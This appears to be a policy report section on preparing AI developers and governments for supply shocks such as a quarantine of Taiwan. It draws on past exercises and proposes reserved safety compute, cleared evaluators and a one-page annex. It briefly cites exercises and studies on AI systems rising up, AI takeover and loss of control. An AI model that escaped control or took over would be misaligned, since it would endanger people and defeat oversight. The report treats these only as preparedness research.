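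On December 17, 2019, South Korea's disease control agency held a tabletop exercise about an unknown form of pneumonia. The team worked out how to identify the cause and test for it, and used those methods when the first suspected COVID-19 patient appeared a month later. An expert who led the exercise called the match "blind luck" but said it had saved a lot of time, according to Taipei Times (2020). The agency had been developing tests for unknown diseases since 2018, so its readiness was only partly luck.

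Toyota is the best example of preparation for one shock helping with a different one. After the 2011 earthquake and Fukushima disaster cut off many of its suppliers, the company told suppliers to stockpile two to six months' worth of chips, as Shirouzu reports in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*. It also built a supply chain tracking system that cut the time needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours, according to Fortune (2021).

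Ten years after the earthquake, the pandemic caused another chip shortage. Toyota kept building cars from its stockpile while competitors closed factories, and in the second quarter of 2021 it outsold General Motors in the United States for the first time, as Fortune (2022) reports. But the stockpile did not last, and Toyota cut planned production for September 2021 by about 40 percent. Carmakers usually avoid stockpiles because they cost money. An AI developer would find one even more expensive, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

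The evidence on exercises is more detailed but weaker. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester practised responding to attacks with many casualties, in one tabletop exercise and one live one. Eight weeks later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the rest did. But the two groups gave similar ratings for their own performance, the clarity of their roles and the coordination of the response.

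Of the 28 people who had attended the live exercise, 24 said it had made a difference, compared with five of the 13 at the tabletop exercise. Some said it had helped them improvise. For example, staff treated injured parents and children together, and a doctor kept operating rooms free for people with head injuries. Skryabina and colleagues call their results strong objective evidence, which is an overstatement because people rated themselves in the survey. The exercises were also recent and closely resembled the attack.

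Institutions also seem to carry over from one crisis to another. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, compares three global crises, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. In 2008, governments could act quickly through central banks and finance ministries. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization had little enforcement power, and countries mostly acted separately.

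Detailed instructions helped mainly when events went as planned, but stockpiles, tracking systems and people who had worked together were useful even when events were unexpected. For an AI developer, this favors a branch that protects resources and names the people in charge over one that tries to predict each day of a crisis.

### What AI exercises and preparedness proposals offer

RAND has run the largest known set of exercises on AI crises. Girven reports that the team ran 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine scenarios. The total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about 13 players per session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

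In one scenario, players advise the US president after learning that China will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) within 12 months. An American company then says it has already succeeded and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six sessions:

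- Players had trouble judging whether the technical claims were true.
- Those who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.
- Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those most worried about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

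A real crisis would probably divide officials in much the same way, so a government that waits until then to decide whom to trust on technical questions will lose time. But nobody has compared players with other officials, so it isn't known whether players would handle a real crisis better.

Two of RAND's other scenarios are about harm from AI itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise about an uprising of AI systems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on an exercise about AI and dangerous viruses, and proposes playbooks that the government could prepare in advance. A Taiwan quarantine would test different skills, such as rationing chips among companies that all have good reasons to want them.

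Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out which preparations are useful across many crises. They wrote 28 scenarios covering AI takeovers, concentrated power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as shutting down a model or working with allies, and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. They judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 in time.

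Mengesha and colleagues ranked coordination among institutions and joint action with other countries near the top under most of their rules for setting priorities. Under a rule that counted only actions able to change the outcome of a crisis, coordination fell sharply and containing a deployed model rose to the top. The research team did the ratings itself, with at most two people rating each item, and describes the ranking as tentative. None of the study's four threat types is a blockade. Still, the study offers some support for preparing contacts and authority before writing detailed scripts.

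Other proposals focus on emergencies that AI causes. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe as an event in which AI kills at least dozens of people or causes billions of dollars in damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and practice them.

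A quarantine of Taiwan would not trigger any of these emergency procedures, because their thresholds are based on harm from AI. But many of the tools would still be useful. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) recommends contingency plans, regular tabletop exercises with companies, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about how to respond to AI incidents.

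### A sample branch for a quarantine of Taiwan

A quarantine is a good case for a branch because companies and officials would still have some freedom to act, and because it could turn into a blockade.

The sample branch has four signposts. If any of them appears, the people responsible for the branch start meeting weekly:

- The Chinese coast guard boards a merchant ship or turns one back.
- Insurers stop covering voyages to Taiwan or raise their prices sharply.
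- The Netherlands or Japan tells its citizens to leave Taiwan, which could take away technicians that the fabs need.
- A supplier warns that AI chips will arrive late.

The branch itself starts only if China turns back or seizes ships on at least three days in one week and a major supplier also expects its AI chips to be more than two weeks late. The chip condition matters because chips can travel by air, so a quarantine at sea might not delay them. But Taiwan's fuel has to arrive by sea, and its natural gas would last only about 10 days, so a supplier could warn of delays soon after the first ships turned back.

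Neither of two recent alarms would have met both conditions. The October 2024 drill ended within a day, and trade continued during the coast guard patrols that began in June 2026. These cases suggest that the trigger can avoid false alarms, but they don't show whether it would catch a real quarantine early enough.

One named person at each organization decides whether the trigger conditions hold, and a deputy can act when that person is absent. The branch ends after 90 days unless the organization renews it, so emergency rules don't become permanent by neglect.

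| When | Who | Action | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Developer | Set a minimum amount of compute for safety work | Illustration |
| Now | Government | Get security clearances for outside evaluators and agree on what they may see | Illustration, building on proposals for evaluators inside companies |
| First week | Developer | Keep safety compute at or above the minimum; cut other work first | Illustration |
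| First week | Developer | Ask for export licenses for foreign safety staff and testers | Illustration |
| First week | Government | Put one office in charge and open an emergency line to each major developer | Mengesha and colleagues; Chatham House |
| First week | Government | Confirm that the US-China channel for AI incidents still works | Adapted from CNAS |
| First week | Research group | Publish finished safety findings that the law allows it to share | Illustration |
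| First quarter | Developer | Postpone a new model if there isn't enough compute to test it | Illustration |
| First quarter | Government | Treat safety testing as essential if it rations chips | Illustration |
| First quarter | Research group | Lend cleared experts to government testers; move others to work that needs few chips | Adapted from Chatham House |
| First quarter | All three | Rehearse what to do if the quarantine becomes a blockade | Adapted from CNAS and Somani and colleagues |

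**Reserved compute** would do the most good at the lowest cost, because the developer can use the chips for safety work all along. The minimum should be a fixed number of chips, as the robust decision-making example shows. It should also cover monitoring, which must grow if AI agents do more work. A developer that uses 200 chips to monitor 1,000 could promise to keep that ratio and let the total shrink. The promise would be worth more if outsiders could check it, for example through a regular report to the company's auditors.

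**Evaluators with security clearances** have to be ready before a crisis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for embedding independent evaluators in leading AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Clearances would let some of them stay if the government classified a model. Evaluators who depend on officials for their clearances might hesitate to criticize those officials, so it would be better to draw evaluators from several organizations.

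**Agreed access terms** would specify which models and records evaluators may see and whom they may tell about a danger. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements before a crisis. Their example is a treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. American officials had a full draft years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. For AI, a company and a government could sign terms that take effect only if the trigger conditions hold. The government might still override them, but its officials would have to explain why they were breaking their own agreement.

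**A line to foreign counterparts** is the least reliable part of the branch, because the US-China channel for AI incidents is new and China has refused military calls during earlier disputes. Chatham House recommends back-channels between officials and exchanges between technical experts. Researchers could therefore agree now on a simple format for warning each other about a dangerous model failure, and publish it so that anyone can use it without asking permission. Sharing scenarios might be a safe way to begin. Mengesha and colleagues point out that allies can exchange them easily because they describe threats without revealing intelligence, and published ones could go to Chinese researchers too.

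### A full branch or one page?

A full branch would include everything in the table, with legal advice, regular exercises and someone to watch the signposts. A one-page annex would contain only the decisions that people are most likely to get wrong under pressure. For a developer, it might read:

1. If expected chip deliveries fall by more than a quarter for a month, safety work keeps at least its minimum number of chips.
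2. The head of safety can veto any cut below that minimum, and only the board can overrule the veto.
3. If we can't test a new model fully, we postpone it.
4. These are the officials, testers and suppliers to call on the first day.
5. We review this page every three months.

The annex doesn't mention Taiwan. It would apply after an earthquake or an export ban as well, and publishing it would not suggest that the company expects a war.

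A safety program with 200 staff uses 800 person-years over four years. A full branch that occupies three people throughout would take 12 person-years, or 1.5 percent of the program's staff time. An annex that needs four weeks to write and agree on, plus a week of work every quarter, would take about 0.4 person-years, or 0.05 percent. Assume that losing a share of staff time reduces the plan's value by the same share, and that the annex saves half as much as the full branch in a crisis.

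| | One-page annex | Full branch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| Share of the plan's value saved in a crisis | 10% | 20% |
| Net gain if *p* is 10% and *q* is 50% | 0.45% | −0.5% |
| Net gain if *p* is 25% and *q* is 50% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Net gain if *p* is 25% and *q* is 90% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

If the developer has an even chance of being able to act, it does better with the annex until the chance of a crisis reaches about 29 percent, and with the full branch above that. A government is much more likely to keep control of its own plan. If *q* is 90 percent, the full branch is better once the chance of a crisis passes about 16 percent.

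The assumption that one page saves half as much as a full branch is a guess. But in the base case, the annex would break even if it saved only 1 percent of the plan's value. For an outside research group with a 10 percent chance of being able to act, it would have to save 5 percent.

A developer should therefore start with the annex and rehearse it for an afternoon each year. If the rehearsal shows that nobody knows who can refuse a request for chips, the developer can fix that immediately. It should write a full branch if the signposts begin to appear or if it finds that a necessary step, such as getting clearances, takes longer than the warning time it expects. Governments have more reason to write a full branch now, because they control the clearances and licenses that other plans would need.
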